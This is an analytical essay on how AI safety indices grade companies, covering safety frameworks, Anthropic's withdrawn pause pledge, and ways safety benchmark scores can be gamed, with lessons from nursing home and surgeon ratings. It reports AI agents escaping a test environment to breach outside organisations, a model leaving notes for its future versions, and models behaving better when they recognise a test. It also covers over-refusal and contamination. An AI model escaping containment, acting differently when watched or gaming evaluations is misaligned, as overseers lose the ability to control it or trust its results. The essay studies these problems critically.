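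OpenAI's framework also shows how hard it can be to tell who makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can reject them, and a committee of the board can reverse the leadership's decision. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an academic analysis, sorts the framework's clauses by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow an action. It concludes that OpenAI requests some risk evaluations but demands none, and that its chief executive can release dangerous models on his own authority. The second conclusion is a little too strong, because the board's committee can overrule him, though nothing obliges it to.

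### Fuller documents, weaker pledges

By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had published a framework, and these frameworks had become more complete as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. The institute still found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe no audit. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review, but the reviewer will check only whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the results were safe.

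The panel gave little credit for just having a framework. xAI, which has one, got a D, only one step above the D− that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got without one. A well-written framework earns much more. If DeepSeek now scores zero in this domain, a C like Google DeepMind's would add a third of a point (2.0 ÷ 6) to its overall score, raising it from 0.47 to 0.80, a D−. DeepSeek could get most of that increase by writing a document, although reviewers also consider whether a company has a safety team.

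Mistral, which has no framework and finished last, told Axios that the index penalises open developers, because businesses can download its models and add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about controls on everyday use. But a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an open developer has more reason than a closed one to say before release which dangerous abilities it tests for.

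The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that prominent members of its panel share its concerns. Such a panel may judge changes in wording harshly, but Anthropic itself has confirmed the main change to its pledge.

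### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), levels of protection that rose with a model's abilities. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind.

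This pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

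Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections, known as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do, but protection against theft by hostile governments is now only a recommendation for the industry. The earlier policy set strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if rivals did less, while the new one sets weaker requirements that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

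One of the danger thresholds changed too. Under the old policy, once a model could do the job of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the written case is now only recommended.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, including some models it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. Outside experts must review a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the public text.

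When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had done less than it hoped, and some of the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. It said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Defining them that way would have been gaming, and outsiders would have struggled to spot it because Anthropic had left those levels largely undefined. It might also have damaged Anthropic's reputation less than openly dropping the pledge.

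According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that its old policy also gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A scorecard that gives a lot of credit for strict pledges could strengthen this incentive.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes Anthropic for "basically giving up on hard commitments" and says the company will instead rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version, had already responded to this kind of criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company could always revise the policy, but acknowledged that readers could easily get the impression that it had tied its own hands.

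Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think a pause pledge gives a company more to lose by releasing a dangerous model, and that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework" in the new reports.

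Both sides therefore agree that the old pledge looked firmer than it was. For more than two years, a grader who read the main text but not the footnote would have given Anthropic too much credit. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so the pledge was never tested.

The institute's panel told Anthropic to reverse the change but still gave its framework a B−, the best grade of the nine. The grade is defensible because the document is still the most detailed and now includes the yearly outside review. But a reader who sees only the B− won't learn that the leading company has just withdrawn its best-known promise. The grade can also go out of date quickly. The sheets cite the version of 29 April, while Anthropic's policy page, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), shows an update on 26 May, a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

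### Do companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to answer this. Fifteen companies made eight promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues used the White House's wording to divide the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they met each one.

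OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where most scored 0%. The paper gives averages of both 17% and 22.9% for this promise, but only 17% is compatible with the scores it reports for individual companies.

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had published themselves, excluding news reports and leaks, so these figures don't show that companies kept about half of their promises. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything and get no credit. A company could also break a promise and still earn the point. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations,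 although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government. Only seven got the point for joining a forum that actually shares information about risks. Fourteen got full credit for marking AI-made images and audio, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers.

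The scorers also had to interpret vague promises, such as "empowering trust and safety teams". Two of them scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, compared with 89% for the 2025 FMTI. Wang and colleagues partly blame the ambiguous wording. If two researchers with a detailed rubric disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a company can easily claim to have kept a promise this vague.

The study is good evidence that most companies hadn't shown how they protect their models' weights, but much weaker evidence about how they behaved. OpenAI's 83% means that it had published something relevant to most of the promises, which is compatible with the C that the institute's panel later gave it for the quality of its practices.

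### OpenAI and California's safety law

A vague promise in a safety framework can cause a dispute once the law requires the developer to keep it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model that OpenAI classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. In February, shortly after its release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

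OpenAI denied this, arguing that it needed the safeguards only for a high-risk model that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this independence, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

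The Midas Project replied that those tests couldn't prove the model lacked the ability, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. But OpenAI's defence depended on its own reading of an unclear sentence and its own tests of an ability it couldn't measure well. A clearer framework would have made that defence harder, so a law like this can reward vague wording unless regulators or graders penalise it.

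### The summer of 2026 as a test of the grades

In July, the institute graded Anthropic first overall and OpenAI ahead on risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June. Later in July, both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

In OpenAI's case, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*). Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). So at least some of the problem probably predates the grades, but the reviewers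 had no way to know about it.

The incident at Hugging Face also tested OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had pledged to halt development if a model reached the "critical" level, whose definition includes carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached that level. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, because another part of the definition requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. Even after a real attack, outsiders couldn't be certain whether the pledge applied.

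The incidents are weak evidence that the grades were worthless. OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment did not imply that nothing would go wrong. The institute had also told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely, and it came closer to identifying the weakness with that advice than with the grade.

The breaches also happened during tests of models' hacking skills, so developers that run more of these tests have more chances for a model to escape. They should still run the tests securely, but a count of accidents will make them look worse than companies that don't test at all.

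Companies also differ in how many incidents they notice and report. Suppose a careful developer has four breaches and reports all of them, while a careless one has ten, notices five and reports one. The public record would make the careless company look four times safer. Nobody knows how many incidents DeepSeek or Mistral has had. Some low-graded companies do have known incidents, though. The institute's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with properly addressing one in which an AI agent acted without permission.

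OpenAI may not deserve full credit for openness in this case. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). But OpenAI then published a detailed account, and it says that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately and published their own report.

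Openness also brought OpenAI more scrutiny. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (4 August 2026), a group of US states asked the company for all its material on several subjects, including staff concerns about safeguards and notes that a model had apparently left for future versions of itself. The states had good reason to ask, but other companies may conclude that saying less is safer.

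To test the grades properly, researchers would need to know how many incidents each company had and how much risky testing it did, which two companies' disclosures can't provide. The disclosures do show that an index should report whether a company had an incident separately from how the company handled it.

### Scoring what companies do

An index could give a company part of the credit for publishing a framework and the rest for applying it to a real model. To earn full marks, the company would have to publish the test results, the threshold it compared them with, and the safeguards it introduced as a result. For example, Anthropic could get credit for activating its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, but not for mentioning higher levels it hadn't defined. A company whose models haven't reached a threshold could still earn full marks by publishing results that show this.

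Graders should score each promise by its weakest condition, including any in a footnote. Anthropic's old pledge would then have scored lower from the start, and the company would have lost fewer points by replacing it with a more honest one. Wang and colleagues also recommend that governments state what evidence would show that a company has kept a promise, and suggest that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months. An index could ask for this evidence and these progress reports.

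A scorecard should also keep a public record of each promise's exact wording, its date and whether the company has kept, broken or withdrawn it. The entry for Anthropic's pause pledge would be "withdrawn in February 2026, with reasons", and the one for OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex would be "disputed". A company should lose the credit for a promise it withdraws, but lose more for one it breaks. Otherwise, it would do better to leave a promise in its framework and ignore it than to admit it had changed its mind.

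Incidents need a different rule because companies decide whether to report them. Suppose a company loses two points for reporting an incident, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. The penalty for hiding one would have to exceed 20 points before hiding lost the company more points on average than reporting, and few indices could deduct that much. It would be simpler to deduct nothing for the report itself and to grade how quickly the company told the people affected, whether it let outsiders investigate, and what it changed. A company that reports promptly should still lose points for serious negligence, but clearly fewer than a company that hides the same incident.

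## Safety benchmarks as a part of the score

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks used to give a model a numerical safety score. It tests the model itself, whereas even strict reviewers of a safety framework are grading what the company wrote. Four of the nine indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain are benchmark results: HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, which both appear on Stanford leaderboards; TrustLLM, developed by 45 research institutions; and a collection from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit.

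A company can't improve these numbers by rewording a document, but it can improve them without making its model any safer.

### From test results to a grade

HELM Safety averages five tests. HarmBench measures whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. SimpleSafetyTests contains plainly harmful requests, and AnthropicRedTeam contains hostile attempts to provoke a bad answer. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social prejudice. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Scores range from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest).

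| Company | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OpenAI | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Anthropic | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
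| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Reviewers set their own weights, so no formula converts these figures into a grade. If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators equally, the four benchmarks would make up about 7% of a company's overall score (4/9 × 1/6). Going from an F to an A on all four would then add about 0.3 points, which would not lift Mistral, which scored 0.33, out of a failing grade.

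The reviewers don't seem to have relied much on the benchmarks. Alibaba Cloud has the best HELM Safety average but got a C− for the domain. xAI matched Google DeepMind's average but got an F, while Google DeepMind got a C. The institute calls benchmark performance "a floor", and its reviewers think a good result shows little more than basic functionality. Even so, the institute tells Mistral to improve its weak benchmark performance, and the quickest way to do that may not be the one that most improves safety.

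### Missing and faulty results

A single faulty result can greatly change a developer's average. Google DeepMind's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.00 on BBQ, although guessing among the three possible answers would get about a third of the questions right. BBQ accepts only an exact match with the expected answer, so Gemini probably gave its answers in the wrong format. Google DeepMind's average of 0.87 evidently leaves out the zero, because including it would lower the average across the five tests to 0.70.

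That correction is sensible, but Mistral didn't receive it. Its 0.14 on BBQ is also worse than guessing, and formatting may have lowered its score too. The published gap between the two companies is 0.20. The gap would be about 0.03 if both BBQ results counted and about 0.07 if neither did.

Alibaba Cloud probably benefited from a missing result. The Center for AI Safety's collection has six tests, on which lower scores are better, but it has no score for Alibaba's model on the test of how well AI agents resist attacks. Alibaba averaged 56.3 on the other five, ahead of DeepSeek, which averaged 60.2 on all six. DeepSeek scored 90.9 on the test that Alibaba was missing. With the same score on that test, Alibaba would have averaged 62.1 and fallen behind DeepSeek.

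At least one of the averages must be wrong, because Google DeepMind's AIR-Bench average is 0.77 while its scores in the benchmark's four risk areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. Meta has no results on any of the four benchmarks.

There is no sign that any company caused these problems. But if an index averages only the available results, a company that expects a bad result does better with no result, so it has a reason to make testing difficult.

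### Training on the test

The prompts in HELM Safety's five tests are public. If they end up in a model's training data (known as contamination), the model can learn the right responses to those prompts without becoming safer in general.

Suppose a model refuses 70% of harmful requests, and a benchmark contains 1,000 of them. The developer trains the model on 300 of these, after which it refuses all 300 but is no better at recognising new ones. Its score rises to 79%:

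(300 + 0.7 × 700) ÷ 1,000 = 0.79

A developer that trains its model on the harmful requests in a published safety benchmark may be acting responsibly, because developers are supposed to train models to refuse such requests and published collections are useful for this. But the model's score on that benchmark then no longer shows how it handles requests it hasn't seen.

Outsiders can't rule out contamination, because no company in the 2025 FMTI earned the point for disclosing how far its training data overlap with its tests. That indicator covers capability tests, but the same training data could contain safety prompts. Outsiders can't easily check for themselves either. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the companies disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their data and gave no outside access to them. Even with full access, searching for the exact wording of test prompts would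 miss paraphrases.

Training on similar prompts may raise a model's benchmark score even if the model never sees paraphrases of the test questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In one experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

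The experiment shows that a developer can gain a lot from data that merely resemble the test. Safety scores might not rise as much, since ArenaHard measures which answers people are likely to prefer. But a model trained on data resembling a safety benchmark might learn to refuse requests written in the benchmark's style and still help someone who words the same request differently.

### Publishing the best of many

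A developer can also gain from luck. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each of which would refuse 80% of all harmful requests. It tests each version on a different random sample of 400 requests. Chance alone spreads the results, with a standard deviation of two percentage points:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02

The best of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true figure.

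| Versions tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 81.7% |
| 10 | 83.1% |
| 27 | 84.0% |

A rival that tests only one version of its model, which refuses 82% of harmful requests, would usually score lower than the best of the ten versions. If someone retested that best version on new requests, its score would fall back to about 80%.

Developers have good reasons to compare versions, and if some really are safer, the public benefits when they release the safest. But outsiders who see only the best score can't tell how much of it is luck. Testing with four times as many requests would halve the advantage from luck.

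The best evidence that companies do this comes from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the site let some developers test many versions privately without having to publish all the results. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival. The size of the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, so not all of it is luck.

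The Arena's operators denied treating anyone unfairly. They said any developer could ask for more tests, and they published a score only for the model a developer released. The publication rule prevents a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the company can still release whichever version scored best. If the operators based the public score only on new votes, most of the luck would disappear, but the company would still have chosen its model for how well it pleases the site's voters.

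The Llama 4 version that ranked near the top was an experimental model that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the one people could download. Singh and colleagues warn that the site doesn't guarantee that the ranked model and the released model are the same.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals'. They disclose this, but it's still a reason to be careful with their claims about favouritism. It matters less for the number of Meta's versions or for the statistical argument, which doesn't depend on motives.

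Some of these findings apply to safety benchmarks better than others. The site measures what people like, so readers can learn almost nothing about safety from its scores, and the 100 points have no equivalent on HELM Safety. But luck affects any score based on a limited sample. Private testing is also easier on a public benchmark, because a developer can download the prompts and run them on as many versions of a model as it likes without telling anyone. Singh and colleagues provide no evidence that companies choose models this way to improve their safety scores.

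The Arena is also the leaderboard that the institute uses when it chooses which companies to grade.

### Favourable test settings

Even without retraining the model, a developer can get a better result by choosing the test conditions. It can switch on filters that some customers won't have, add instructions that make the model more cautious, or allow an attacker only one attempt.

A safety score can depend heavily on how many times testers try each attack. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, a developer that tries it once per request can report that its model is 99% safe. Someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful for judging the risk from a determined criminal.

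Stanford chooses the settings for HELM Safety, but companies can choose the settings for the tests in their own system cards. Outsiders can check a company's settings only if it publishes its code and prompts, which companies rarely do for risk tests.

Readers also need to know which version of a model was tested. The HELM results for Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud are for preview versions, which may differ from the final products. xAI's result is for Grok 4.3, while the institute's evidence on dangerous capabilities is for Grok 4.1.

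Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, judge the answers on every HELM Safety test except BBQ. A developer could also train its model to phrase answers in ways these judges score highly, though nothing in the results suggests that anyone has.

### Refusing too much

The easiest way to do well on many safety benchmarks is to refuse more. AIR-Bench, for example, consists of 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, and a model's score is the share it appropriately refuses. People checked that all the prompts were harmful, which makes the test fairer in one respect, but a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would still get full marks.

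HELM Safety includes XSTest to detect excessive refusals, but it counts for only a fifth of the average. A model that answered BBQ's multiple-choice questions correctly and refused everything else could score at least 0.80, as much as DeepSeek's model and far more than Mistral's.

Z.ai's results only partly fit a pattern of over-refusal. Its model, GLM 5.1, has the highest AIR-Bench score, 0.94, and by far the lowest XSTest score, 0.46, as expected of a model that refuses too readily. But such a model should also do well on SimpleSafetyTests, where GLM 5.1 has the lowest score.

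The Center for AI Safety reports results from a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions about viruses that only an expert would ask. GLM 5.1 scored 98.4. Lower is better, so the score is presumably the percentage of questions a model answers. GLM 5.1 apparently refused less than 2% of these questions but 94% of the harmful requests in AIR-Bench. Someone would have to read its answers to find out why the rates differ so much. Over-refusal may be part of the explanation, and so may a technical fault in one of the tests.

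Benchmark makers can discourage over-refusal by pairing each harmful request with a similar but harmless one and reporting the results for both. Suppose model A refuses 95% of the harmful requests and answers 60% of the harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. A scores higher if only refusals of harmful requests count, but B scores higher, 90 to 60, if each model's score is the lower of its two results.

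Paired tests work less well when experts disagree about what is harmless. Answers to many questions about viruses would help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack, so the test maker has to decide which response counts as correct. A company with a different policy could then lose points for a reasonable decision.

### Recognising a test

A model may also behave better in a test than with real users. Benchmark prompts often look artificial, and a model trained on many of them can learn to be more careful with prompts in that style, even if the developer didn't intend it.

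Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it doesn't. If it recognises 70% of a benchmark's prompts as tests, it will score 93.3% (0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 80). In real use, it will comply with 20% of harmful requests, about three times the 6.7% that the score suggests.

There is some evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed activity inside the model that they associated with recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some cases. These tests put the model in invented situations, so they don't show how much recognition affects a HELM Safety score. Many of HELM's prompts are blunt enough to be easily recognised as tests, but a model might refuse such blunt requests outside a test too.

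Some developers have started to check whether their models recognise tests. Meta had Apollo Research, an outside testing group, check Muse Spark for this, though the institute's grading sheets don't give the result. xAI's framework calls for more natural test environments. Testers could also use real conversations with personal details removed, if users agree. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen.

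### When safety scores measure capability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models on common safety benchmarks, general capability and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work and announce progress on safety, which is what "safetywashing" means.

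The improvement can still be real. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request for help making a weapon, and its users benefit whatever the reason. The score is misleading only as evidence of how much a company has invested in safety. A more capable model can also do more damage when its safeguards fail, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

The institute includes the Center for AI Safety's collection partly to avoid this problem. Citing Ren and colleagues, it says the six tests have a low correlation with capability. This may be true of the collection as a whole, but scores on at least one test could easily improve with capability. That test measures the gap between a model's confidence in its answers to very difficult academic questions and its accuracy. Suppose two models always claim to be 90% confident. One gets 20% of the answers right, so its error is 70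 points, while a more capable one gets 50% right, so its error is only 40. The second scores much better only because it answers more questions correctly.

*Safetywashing* points out that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good. A test that scored models at random would have no correlation with capability.

An index could show each model's safety score next to the average for models of similar capability. If a model beat that average, and its developer hadn't trained it on the test, the score would be better evidence that the developer had done something for safety beyond making the model more capable.

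### Secret and fresh test items

The most direct defence against contamination is to keep the test secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does this with the safety benchmark it describes in *AILuminate* (2025). It paid suppliers to write new prompts and drew two sets at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts for every type of hazard. Developers can use the practice set to prepare, and MLCommons has published a tenth of it to show outsiders what the prompts are like. It keeps the other set confidential and uses it for official grades. It also holds prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set and use to look for signs that developers have tuned their models to the test.

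Having two matching sets makes it easier to detect cheating by training a model on the practice prompts. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 90% of prompts of a certain type. With 1,000 prompts in each set, its two scores should normally differ by less than about 2.7 percentage points. A model that scored 98% on the practice set and 90% on the official one would almost certainly have learned the practice prompts.

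But a model could do equally well on the practice and official sets and still be unsafe elsewhere. The prompts in both sets come from the same pool, so training on the practice set also prepares a model for the official one. The experiment with Arena data suggests that this can help a lot even if the sets share no prompts. MLCommons also left more advanced prompting techniques for later versions, so a good result on the first version doesn't show that a model can resist a skilled attacker.

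Testers also struggle to keep a test secret from the company whose model they are testing. When they use a closed model over the internet, every prompt passes through the developer's computers. Google DeepMind told the institute that it doesn't log or keep what its outside testers send. OpenAI offers to delete such data on request when technically possible, but says it isn't always possible before a release. Outsiders have to trust both companies. With open models like Mistral's, testers can download the weights and run the test on their own machines, so the developer never sees the prompts.

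Using new prompts in each round limits the damage from a leak but makes results harder to compare over time. If a model scores 85% one year and its successor scores 88% on different prompts, the new prompts may just have been easier. To find out, testers would have to run the old model on the new prompts too, which costs more and may be impossible if the company has withdrawn that model.

Limiting submissions makes it harder for a developer to get a high score by luck. Singh and colleagues suggest that each developer should have at most three versions in private testing at any time, and that the site should permanently publish every result. The second rule matters more, because with only the first, Meta could still have tested its 27 versions in nine rounds of three. Neither rule would help with a public benchmark, because a developer can run the test on its own computers.

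### Using benchmarks in an index

An index should therefore give most weight to secret tests that it runs itself or commissions from an independent group. The testers should buy access like any other customer, so that the company can't easily identify them or supply a special version of its model. They should run the test once, on the version most customers use, soon after that version's release. Buying access would also let them test any company that sells access to its model, even if it doesn't cooperate.

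Public benchmarks can still reveal serious weaknesses. Mistral's 0.47 on HarmBench is worrying because companies can prepare for a public test. A score of 0.99 is much weaker evidence of safety, because preparation might explain it. An index could use public tests only as a minimum standard and give no extra credit for exceeding it.

Each result should come with its margin of error and a matching result for harmless requests. If a test fails for technical reasons, the index should repeat it or leave it out for every company. If a company prevents a test, the index should report this and give the company no credit for it, because otherwise a company with an unsafe model might get its best score by preventing the test.

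## What gamed ratings in other fields show

The AI indices are too new to show which remedies keep working. The FMTI dates from 2023, and companies have had little time to adapt to secret safety tests. Nursing homes, surgeons, universities and governments have been publicly rated for much longer, and researchers have measured what some of them did to look better.

### Nursing homes: from self-reports to payroll records

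Since 2008, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars. Inspectors visit each home and set an initial rating. The home's staffing levels and its residents' health can then add or remove up to two stars, and for years the agency relied on the homes' own reports for both. Brookings' *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016) points out that an average home with three stars from the inspectors could therefore reach five using data it had reported itself.

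After the star ratings came out, one-star nursing homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%, according to Brookings. Brookings also found that the agency had no audits to detect or deter inflated figures.

Researchers tried to estimate how many nursing homes inflated their figures. They compared the ratings of 1,219 Californian homes from 2009 to 2013 with the homes' finances and with complaints to the state health department, Becker's Hospital Review reports. If care was improving, complaints should have fallen as ratings rose. The researchers concluded that between 6% and 12.5% of homes probably inflated their reports, according to the trade publication McKnight's. That would be about 73 to 152 homes in the sample. Ratings also tended to improve more at homes with more money at stake. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, so they can't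 prove that any particular home lied.

Since 2017, nursing homes have had to submit daily staffing figures from their payroll records, and in spring 2018 the agency began using them in the public ratings. The homes still submit the data themselves, but a home that reports a nurse it doesn't employ now also has to falsify her hours and wages in records that an auditor can check.

The change soon affected the ratings. In July 2018, 1,387 of the 15,616 homes, about 9%, had only one star for staffing because they had gone without a registered nurse on too many days, sent figures the government couldn't verify, or sent none at all, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. A home that hid its records therefore did no better than one with bad records, whereas a missing benchmark result can raise an AI developer's average.

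*Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) used the payroll data to track about 15,650 homes, and revealed that they had 17% less staff at weekends than on weekdays, and 38% less time from registered nurses. Homes with more staff also tended to do better in inspections, which suggests that the payroll measure reflects real differences between homes.

This remedy has the best evidence of any in these cases, though the evidence shows only that the agency now measures staffing better, not that residents get better care. The new measure also had gaps. In 2018 about 7% of homes reported at least 30 days on which they had fallen short of a staffing requirement, but families couldn't see this because the stars depended on quarterly averages. In July 2022 the agency used the payroll data for a major revision of the staffing rating, as *Incorporating staffing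 instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite* describes. Even so, *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (2026) found that official turnover figures miss a growing number of short-term workers.

The agency replaced only one of the homes' two sets of self-reported figures. It still takes most of the data on residents' health from the homes, and *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (2023) cites two national studies that found substantial underreporting. The inspections take place every 9 to 15 months, and critics cited in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* say homes can predict them well enough to fix problems just before the inspectors arrive.

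An AI index that verified only some answers would probably have the same problem. If it checked computing power against invoices but accepted whatever companies wrote about data workers, a company that wanted to exaggerate could do so in the unchecked answers.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both in November of that year. The two states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look incompetent.

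The adjustment didn't remove the incentive to turn difficult patients away. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons. A surgeon can see signs of illness that a database leaves out. A weak surgeon can look almost as good as a strong one by operating mostly on healthy people. And because each surgeon has few patients, a couple of unexpected deaths can put a good surgeon at the bottom of the table, which hurts the surgeon more than a couple of lucky results would help. In one survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

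A survey can't show how much this changed, so Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They compared bypass patients with all elderly patients who had a heart attack, because hospitals have a lot of choice about whom to offer a bypass but very little about whom to admit with a heart attack. They measured how ill patients had already been by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year.

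| Change in previous year's hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

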